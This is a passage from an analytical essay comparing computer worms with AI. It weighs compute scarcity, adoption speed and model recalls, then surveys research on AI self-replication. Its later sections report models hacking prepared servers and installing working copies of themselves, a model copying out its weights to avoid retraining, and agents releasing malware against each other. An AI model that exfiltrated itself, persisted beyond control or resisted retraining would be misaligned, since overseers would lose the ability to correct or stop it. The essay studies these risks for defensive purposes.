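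Mirai needed constant reinfection to survive, because restarting a device removed it. While the botnet held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, new infections roughly balanced removals, so its reproduction number was about 1. Restarting devices more often would have helped, but many devices remained vulnerable after a restart and were soon reinfected. Owners or network operators had to block the way Mirai got in to keep it off a device permanently.

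### More than a nuisance

Joy had treated replication on computer networks as little more than a nuisance. The Slammer worm did no more damage than he had allowed for, and it contained no code meant to cause harm. Even so, airlines cancelled flights, cash machines stopped working, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who measured the worm, pointed out in an announcement carried by the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the disks of infected machines.

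The Witty worm destroyed data on about 12,000 computers in March 2004. It attacked a flaw announced only a day earlier, so people had almost no chance to patch. Moore and colleagues had warned after Slammer that faster worms would make such small groups of machines worth attacking.

Joy's description became less reassuring as people relied more on networks. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked files on more than 200,000 computers, and British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments as a result. NotPetya, released a month later, caused damage that the US government put at about $10 billion. But Joy was right that this harm differs in kind from a plague. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its computers to NotPetya and reinstalled about 45,000 of them in ten days.

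### Did the cures catch up?

The fastest worms finished spreading before anyone could write a warning, so Brown and Duguid's claim that networks also spread warnings and cures did not hold for these worms. Worms can also block the connections that would carry help. Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted a warning about the Morris worm six and a half hours after its release, with advice on how to stop it, but the computers that should have passed it on were overloaded or disconnected, so most people got it too late. Conficker switched off automatic updates and blocked the websites of security companies.

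Some programmers tried to stop worms with programs that spread the same way. Welchia, released in August 2003, was written to remove Blaster, a worm that Antonakakis and colleagues list with a doubling time of nine minutes, and to install Microsoft's patch. Its traffic disrupted networks that were already struggling. Hajime, which competed with Mirai for the same devices, removed rival programs and closed the openings they used, according to Radware's *The Rise of the Botnets*. But nobody knew what its author planned to do with the devices. Like the worms they remove, such programs copy themselves and take over people's machines without permission, and their authors may not be able to stop them.

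Brown and Duguid's claim holds up better for slower outbreaks and for repairs sent out from a central source. A patch against WannaCry had been available for two months, but many organisations had not installed it. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher, stopped most of the worm's spread within hours by buying an unregistered web address he had noticed in its code, for about $10. Copies that could reach the address shut themselves down. Hutchins had bought it to track the infections and did not know that it would stop them.

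## The argument that AI does not fit the pattern

One reason to doubt that an argument about worms and replicators carries over to AI is that anyone who wants to build a leading AI system has to buy or rent a huge number of specialised machines and find the electricity to run them. The Slammer worm, by contrast, ran on computers that other people had bought, connected to the internet and left unpatched. Organisations also take up new tools slowly, companies can switch off models that run on their own servers, and the danger from AI may have little to do with how fast it spreads.

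### Scarce chips and very large buildings

Joy feared technologies that would need no rare materials or large facilities. Frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, needs both. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. At full power, it would use as much electricity as nearly 800,000 average American homes.

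Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in total in 2026, much of it in data centres. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported this total, a 77 percent rise from 2025, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

AI chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. This makes compute a chokepoint for controlling AI, as the central index was for Napster. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Freitas hoped that satellites could find replicators by their waste heat, and the Colossus 2 data centre can give off nearly a gigawatt of heat from a fixed site.

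Scarcity does not prevent exponential growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that investment by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or doubled roughly every year and a half. But for each doubling, the companies must approve budgets twice as large. Three more doublings from the 2026 plans would bring the four companies' spending to $5.8 trillion a year, close to a fifth of what the American economy produces. Unless AI makes the economy much larger, spending will have to slow before then.

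The United States has been using this chokepoint since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of the best AI chips to China. Chinese companies have continued to train strong models with older chips, smuggled chips and hardware rented abroad, though the rules have probably slowed them down.

### Expensive to build, cheap to copy

Scarcity mainly keeps others from matching the newest systems, because matching an older one keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI measured this on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other levels of performance, it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, although the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

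Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, assembled a larger set of prices and found that they fell more slowly, by about five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. Estimates vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* cites one study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

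Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more costly models. So the best performance can become more expensive even while matching last year's best gets cheaper. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which could also stop prices from falling for a while.

Low prices do not give the public control of a model, because a company can cut its prices and still keep the model on its own servers. Joy's premise of easy access fits open-weight models better, since anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI first estimated, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average. It puts the lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap in scores is about the same as that between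 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

That may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Faulty hosting may explain some of the difference, because private testers often run open models through outside companies. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for figuring out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

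Even so, open models have become good enough for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did anything economically valuable with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, released about a year and a half later, can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

When a closed model shows a dangerous new skill, the lag gives defenders some months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skill. In cyber security, six or seven months may be too short. Slammer's victims had about that long to install a patch but had not installed it. Defenders can now use AI to find flaws sooner, but people still have to install the patches.

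In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen argued against relying on scarcity to limit AI. Governments have some hope of limiting nuclear weapons because enriched uranium stays hard to get. AI, he argued, consists mostly of ideas, which improve and spread while computing gets cheaper, so a system that takes massive resources today will take very little later. His example was GPT-3, which small open-source groups with modest budgets could beat within a few years.

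This argument is stronger for old capabilities than for new ones. A company still has to train each new open-weight model on a large cluster, which few can do, and then decide to publish it. If these companies stopped publishing, the lag would grow. Running the largest open models also takes more than a laptop, although smaller ones run on cheap devices. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would need the memory of 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips. People can rent that many chips for tens of dollars an hour, so Joy's premise of cheap access is roughly right for running last year's best system, but it doesn't hold for building next year's.

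### How fast organisations change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't rely on scarcity at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its capabilities improve very fast. They divide the process into four parts:

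- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption increases, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work.

On this account, fast invention does little until the other parts catch up. Factory owners could buy electric power for nearly 40 years before its effect showed up clearly in productivity statistics. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit by itself. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, and they needed years of experiment to learn how.

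Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption further wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

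Such caution also slows learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because each step on real roads had to be safe before the next could begin. *Lab vs. Life* infers that every round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is widely in use. It also mentions that an AI trained very heavily on tasks such as coding might avoid this delay by picking up general skills that it could apply elsewhere without much practice.

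The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve itself to superhuman levels within about ten years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If people can do that, the long loop for cars reflects how much data current AI needs, and later systems may need less. This is a fair objection to treating 20 years as a fixed minimum, but a few months understates what a learner needs, because a teenager has already had about 16 years of practice at seeing and moving.

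The AI Futures Project's main objection is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. Doctors, lawyers and officials can use a chatbot without waiting for their employer's approval. The project cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62 percent of programmers used AI to help write code, and 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Among legal professionals, the share using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

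These figures are weak evidence of how much work people do with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user, and the legal survey came from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

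Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point using a survey from August 2024. Forty percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

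A low share doesn't prove slow growth, though. If AI's share of working hours began at 0.5 percent and doubled every year, it would pass 30 percent in six years. A single survey can't show whether that is happening, so the share's rate of change matters more than its current level.

### Adoption figures that disagree

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
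| ChatGPT's weekly users | 100 million, November 2023 | 800 million, October 2025 | About 8 months |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 800 million, October 2025 | 900 million, February 2026 | A little over two years |
| US firms using AI | 18 percent | 22 percent, eight months later | A little over two years |
| Large firms expanding their use of AI agents | 27 percent, 2025 | 40 percent, 2026 | About 21 months |
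| Firms reporting any effect of AI on profit | 37 percent, 2025 | 37 percent, 2026 | No growth |

The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI. The figures for US firms come from a Census Bureau question, as reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). The last two rows come from *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026). In those rows, "large" means revenue above $1 billion, and agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

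ChatGPT's early growth looked exponential for longer than critics expected. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objects to a popular chart that shows the service reaching 100 million users in two months. It says that ChatGPT had only 200 million users a year later, so growth must have slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. But the 100 million figure is an estimate of monthly users, while OpenAI's later figures count weekly users, so the comparison understates the growth. Weekly users then doubled twice by October 2025. Growth has slowed since then, and three more doublings would bring the number of users close to the world's population of 8.3 billion.

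The business figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Use is rising steadily, and agents are spreading quickly among large firms, but the share of firms that see any effect on profit hasn't changed. This is roughly what we would expect if companies have bought the tools but not yet reorganised their work around them. The share of large firms using agents also can't keep doubling for long, because one more doubling would take it from 40 to 80 percent.

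The revenue figures are very different, and the AI Futures Project suggests that what people will pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to them. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion by August 2026, which means it doubled about every three months. Both kinds of figure can be right if a minority of customers, especially software companies, use AI far more heavily each month while most firms try it cautiously. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask how intensively people use AI, but the rapid growth in use among some customers supports their opponents.

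How much a minority of fast adopters matters depends on whom they harm. A hospital can protect its patients from unproven AI by waiting for better evidence, even if other hospitals don't wait, but waiting doesn't protect them from a criminal who adopts AI at once. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. When they wrote, they had seen no example of this in high-stakes work, and they call the speed of adoption a key thing to track.

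The AI Futures Project thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most. AI companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation, so slow change in hospitals or car factories would not hold them back. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, a large omission because armed forces have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, though they would still expect outside limits to hold.

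Both sides expect gradual change, meaning change without a sudden jump. But the AI Futures Project points out that exponential curves are gradual too. It compares them to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher or lower than the points next to it. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that AI's impacts may come slowly at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

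The AI Futures Project's best historical example is the start of the Covid pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps he called "growthers" and "base-raters". The growthers extended the curve of cases and expected a disaster. The base-raters knew the same curve but thought that most things usually change slowly. The growthers were right, and waiting for certainty was a mistake. But extending the curve was right because Covid cases were doubling every few days in many places, far faster than governments could respond. Nobody has shown that AI's spread among ordinary firms outpaces governments by nearly as much.

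### Calling a model back

Most people use AI through a company's servers, which gives the company control that people who wrote computer worms never had. This arrangement is close to the central server that Kurzweil wanted for nanomachines. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users too much. In July xAI's Grok praised Hitler on X for several hours before the company stopped it. Both companies responded within hours or days, a short time compared with almost any doubling time in AI.

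Even so, withdrawing a model can be hard once people rely on it, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company brought the old model back for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A hospital or a power company that had built its daily work around a model would have a stronger reason to object than users who had lost a chatbot they liked.

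Central control also means that one fault can reach everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if many products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit all of them. They compare this to the Windows worms of the 2000s. Repairing the model would also fix every product, but the company has to notice the problem and be willing to act.

Nobody can withdraw published weights in this way. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. If 10,000 people have copied a model and the authorities get 99.9 percent of them to delete it, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can duplicate it to replace the rest. As with file sharing, pressure on websites and cloud companies would not reach the most determined users.

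Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. Nielsen notes that people quickly got around the restrictions in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and used it to make fake pornography of real people. He compares elaborate safety schemes to a soup with 123 ingredients that becomes poisonous if the cook gets one slightly wrong. If many groups are making the soup, each has to get it right every time.

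The open-weight lag therefore limits how much a recall can achieve. If a company withdraws a closed model because it is dangerous, an open model of similar ability may appear four months later, or somewhat later if the danger is in cyber attacks. Four months is useful if people know what to fix and start at once, but it is very little time if a legislature has to pass a law first.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should stop trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think the knowledge is already too widespread, and that monitoring data centres will become impractical as training gets cheaper. They prefer "resilience", which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong, for example with early warning systems and stronger defences against cyber attacks. For biological weapons, they would control dangerous materials and equipment, which an attacker would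 need even with a chatbot's advice.

The AI Futures Project agrees with many of these measures but doubts that wide availability makes a quick response easier. It suggests that a government could tighten financial sanctions more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also expects large companies' systems to become dangerous long before open ones, so rules for a few companies could do a lot of good even if they don't last. That seems right while the newest capabilities stay expensive, which is also when a recall works best.

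*The Boring Truth About AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), by the business scholar Amar Bhidé, argues that AI is less like nuclear weapons than like telephones or vaccines, because like them it develops slowly through the efforts of a great many people. Bhidé adds that this process defies control from the top. If so, people may have time to adapt, but nobody could withdraw the technology.

### Danger without spread

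Fast growth is not enough to make something dangerous. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, and the mobile game Pokémon Go both gained users faster in their first days than ChatGPT did. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* uses both to show that early growth is weak evidence of a product's importance, and notes that Threads "ended up being something of a dud." AI Impacts similarly objected that arguments from speed apply to too many technologies.

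AI could also be dangerous without growth in the number of users. If a company trained a system that was much better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, and that had aims its developers failed to notice, the system could do great harm from a single data centre before anyone outside the company had used it. A system that obeyed an owner with bad aims could do the same. Nielsen worries that there may be a simple recipe for mass killing that nobody has yet found, and that a very capable AI could find it, in which case a single answer would be enough to make mass killing possible.

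The phrase "one system" can also be misleading, because anyone with enough chips can run many copies of a system at once. Nielsen writes that anyone able to create one artificial John von Neumann, the mathematician, could produce an army of them. One company might own all the copies and run them only in its own buildings. Capability would then increase greatly without any diffusion, and the main limit would be the supply of compute.

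Narayanan and Kapoor reply that power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, makes a system dangerous, and that capability brings power only if people allow it. Banks don't let a new employee move millions of dollars without a second signature, and they can treat software the same way. Engineers can give a system only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, and add circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system with badly chosen aims to fail long before it gets an important job. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would not send it on another errand.

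Testing can catch faults that a system shows, but a system that understood it was being tested could behave well until it had more access. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They note that developers already test for it and have the advantage of being able to examine a model's internal workings. The AI Futures Project thinks these methods suit systems of roughly human ability but would fail on much more capable ones. It also doubts that companies will be as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor assume, and points out that xAI released Grok to millions of people without noticing how it would interpret its instructions.

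Part of this disagreement can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That counts against the idea that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out in their essay, and this differs from persuading a guard to open a locked door.

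AI can be dangerous without spreading, but that doesn't rebut the worry about growth. The worry shifts from the number of copies to what a single system can do, and the countermeasures change too. Defenders stopped worms by removing copies or reducing the number of machines they could infect. Neither would help against one very capable system in its developer's own data centre. The useful steps there are to limit its compute, test it before use and restrict what it can reach.

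Doubling times still matter, because tests and safeguards take time to develop. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months, and a reliable safety test takes a year to design and approve. By the time the test is ready, it has to work on systems that can complete tasks eight times as long as systems could when the design work began.

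## Whether AI can spread by copying itself

An AI system that put working copies of itself on other people's computers would be a replicator in Joy's sense, and its growth would follow the same arithmetic as a computer worm's. Several research groups have tested whether current models can do this, and some models can, on machines the researchers prepared for the tests. There is no publicly known case of an AI model spreading this way on the open internet.

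Spreading by copying itself is harder for a language model than it was for the Slammer worm. The model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a copy of them does nothing until a computer with enough memory loads it. To spread further, the copy also needs a harness, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools.

### What a replicator needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) is a set of tests based on four things that an AI replicator would have to do:

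- obtain its own weights, which their owner may be guarding
- install itself on new machines
- get the money or computing power to run more copies
- persist, meaning keep its access to those machines and stay out of human control

Black, Stickland and colleagues built tests of the skills an AI would need to spread by copying itself. They split these skills into 20 families of tasks, from opening a cloud account to making a copy that can make another copy. They simulated the banks and cloud companies and tested each skill separately.

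The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. But that score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which is

1 − (1 − p)^10

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. It passes one half when p is only about 7 percent. On a real system, the earlier failures might already have set off an alarm.

Models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated identity check and struggled to get model weights past realistic security or to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

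How much these failures matter depends on the replicator. A closed model has to steal its weights, but anyone can download those of an open-weight model. A replicator that runs on hijacked machines doesn't have to pay for computers, so it may never face an identity check. An open-weight model on hijacked machines therefore avoids much of what was difficult in the tests, but it still has to break into the machines, run on unfamiliar hardware and keep its access.

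*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a later report in which the Institute's measure of this ability rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The success rate grew twelvefold in two years, but it can't double again because it can't exceed 100 percent.

Two leading developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but demoted it to a "checkpoint" in its 2024 policy and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in the 2026 version. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so replication no longer delays a release.

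### Breaking in and setting up a copy

Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together. They told a model to break into a server and install a working AI model there without human help. The server was deliberately easy to break into and had the chips and disk space the copy needed. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions.

| Model doing the work | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
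|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

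Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate got the most attention, but Claude was installing Qwen3.5-122B rather than copying itself, because its own weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Air and colleagues use the result to estimate how often open-weight models will succeed at copying themselves once they are as capable as Claude. That is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence of how far Claude could spread Qwen now. The copies Claude installs would have to make the next copies themselves, and they would succeed at Qwen's much lower rate.

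The Qwen models copied themselves. The smaller one ran on a single data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and it is small enough to fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

Claude models improved most at the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in every run where they didn't refuse, but they rarely left a working copy behind. Opus 4.6 was much better at installing and starting the software. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep improving that skill, because customers want coding agents that can set up software on an unfamiliar machine. It would be difficult to train a useful coding agent without that skill.

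Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the result of a successful run and had it attack a second server, then repeated this with a third. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of the second-round runs and 6 percent of the third-round runs, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. But the researchers had prepared every machine and arranged for each copy to find the next one.

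Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he accepts that the research is valuable and probably a first, but expects much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Size is a large part of the problem, because sending so much data to every new victim is hard to hide. The files for Qwen3.5-122B come to about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer, which fitted into a single 404-byte packet.

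The largest models would have even more trouble copying themselves. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert says a system as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because it needs too much computing power.

### A worm that chooses its attacks

In June 2026 a group at the University of Toronto described a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine it reaches. Earlier worms carried fixed attacks, so repairing a particular flaw could stop them. The Toronto worm spread across a test network of Linux and Windows computers and smaller connected devices, which had flaws common on company networks.

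The worm ran its model on machines it had captured, so the attacker didn't have to supply computing power for each new infection. It could also use captured machines to extend its reach, so not every victim had to be powerful enough to run a model. That weakens one of the main limits on the Palisade method. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on AI worms, the group kept the worm on an isolated network and withheld some operational details to prevent misuse.

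### Small models on cheap devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether a replicator could do without data centres, and found that it partly could. *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B set up AI software on eight of nine kinds of hardware, ranging from hobbyists' circuit boards to data-centre chips.

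Anthropic also split a larger model, Gemma4-26B, across 15 unbranded Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 100-word paragraph would take nearly six minutes.

The test of spreading across a network used eight simulated Android devices with an entrance deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up over a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the process without GLM-5.2 directing it.

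This experiment has the same gap as the Claude result. The model that could do the copying was too big for the devices, and the models that fitted could not do it reliably. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that Anthropic stressed it had not shown an AI system spreading on its own across real household devices.

Anthropic expects the gap to close soon. Extrapolating from small models' past improvement on Epoch AI's index of general capability, it estimated that a model of about 30 billion parameters could be good enough by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that Anthropic expects small replicators that carry their own weights to follow soon afterwards.

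The forecast is at least specific enough to check. But a general index does not reliably predict performance on one long, intricate task, because two models with the same score can differ greatly in how often they make a fatal mistake late in the task. A small model that passed the test would also still run on very slow hardware.

Such a network would have little computing power. Anthropic considered one the size of Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, it could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Together they would do about as much work as 40 H100 chips, which anyone could rent for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give.

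A criminal who only wanted AI computing would be foolish to get it this way. The advantage would be that no cloud company could turn it off.

Splitting a model across many devices also makes each copy fragile. Suppose each box has a 1 percent chance per day of being unplugged, and a copy needs all 15 of its boxes for six days to set up another. The chance that none drops out is

0.99^(15 × 6) ≈ 40 percent

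so most attempts would fail unless spare boxes could take over.

### Whether it counts as self-replication

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought Anthropic's post was an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis.

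*What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports Michael Bailey's view that the test conditions were trivial and that "self-replication" is a misnomer. He seems right about the GLM-5.2 experiment, where one model installed a different one. His criticism is less fair to the Qwen runs at Palisade, where the model, its harness and the original instruction all moved to the new machine and started again.

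Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found Anthropic's results unsurprising and in line with other recent work. But in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), he cautioned that nobody had independently verified them. He was then more worried about people using AI to improve their own hacking.

A replicator can spread without a goal of its own if somebody launches it on purpose, as people did with the worms. Whether a model would start copying itself unprompted is a separate question. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took the chance to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials,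 against a comparison rate of 0.5 percent.

Other goals can lead to copying too. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had competing objectives for a shared piece of software and released self-copying programs against one another. The programs were ordinary malware and did not contain Claude, but the experiment shows that an AI system can cause uncontrolled copying without moving its own weights.

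An AI agent may be able to spread without copying a model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw, points out that small text files define such an agent. These files take up about 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of the size of Qwen3.5-122B. An agent could copy them and have whatever model was available carry out their instructions.

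Agents that copy themselves but use a model hosted elsewhere would be small, but they would depend on whoever runs the model. A company that noticed such agents using its service could cut them off, much as a court shut down Napster's index. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* explains that Anthropic also considered a replicator that uses a commercial AI service through stolen accounts. This would have the same weakness. Replicators that carry their own model weights avoid this dependence but have to move enormous files.

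### Hours and days instead of seconds

Anthropic's report gives its imagined replicator "a doubling time of days", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. Anthropic's researchers called their estimates of speed and reach rough because they came from one kind of gadget and one past botnet. On the TV boxes, setting up the software would take the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours, not counting the time needed to find a device and get into it.

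Copying was much faster on Palisade's prepared servers, at 30 to 60 minutes. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and a third of the attempts succeed, the total grows by a third every hour. It then doubles in

0.693 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 hours

as long as there are always more servers to attack.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Growth in ten days, if nothing limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds as reported | Past any physical limit |
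| Qwen3.6-27B on prepared servers | About 2.4 hours | Past any physical limit |
| Qwen3.5-9B on TV boxes | 28 to 51 hours | 26-fold to 380-fold |
| Gemma4-26B on TV boxes | 71 to 150 hours | 3-fold to 10-fold |

Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a Mandiant figure that Air and colleagues cite. In that time, a single copy on TV boxes would have become a few hundred at most, even if every attempt worked. People would have time to analyse it, agree on a repair and start sending the repair out, whereas Slammer had finished spreading long before anyone could respond.

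But slow growth can still produce many copies. Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each, but a growing number of copies would share that work. Going from one copy of Gemma to 133,000 takes about 17 doublings, or seven to fifteen weeks at 71 to 150 hours per doubling. This assumes that no attempt fails and nobody removes a copy, so it is close to the fastest case for that hardware.

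To stop a replicator that doubles every three days, defenders would have to keep removing half of its copies in under three days, compared with less than ten seconds for Slammer.

Clean-ups of household devices have taken much longer than three days. On Telefónica's Colombian network, which was one of the successes against Mirai, the number of infected devices halved about every 25 days, after allowing for reinfections. Many owners of TV boxes would never know that theirs had a problem. If the response were no better than it was to Mirai, even a replicator that took a week to double could keep growing.

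### Whether it would be harder to remove

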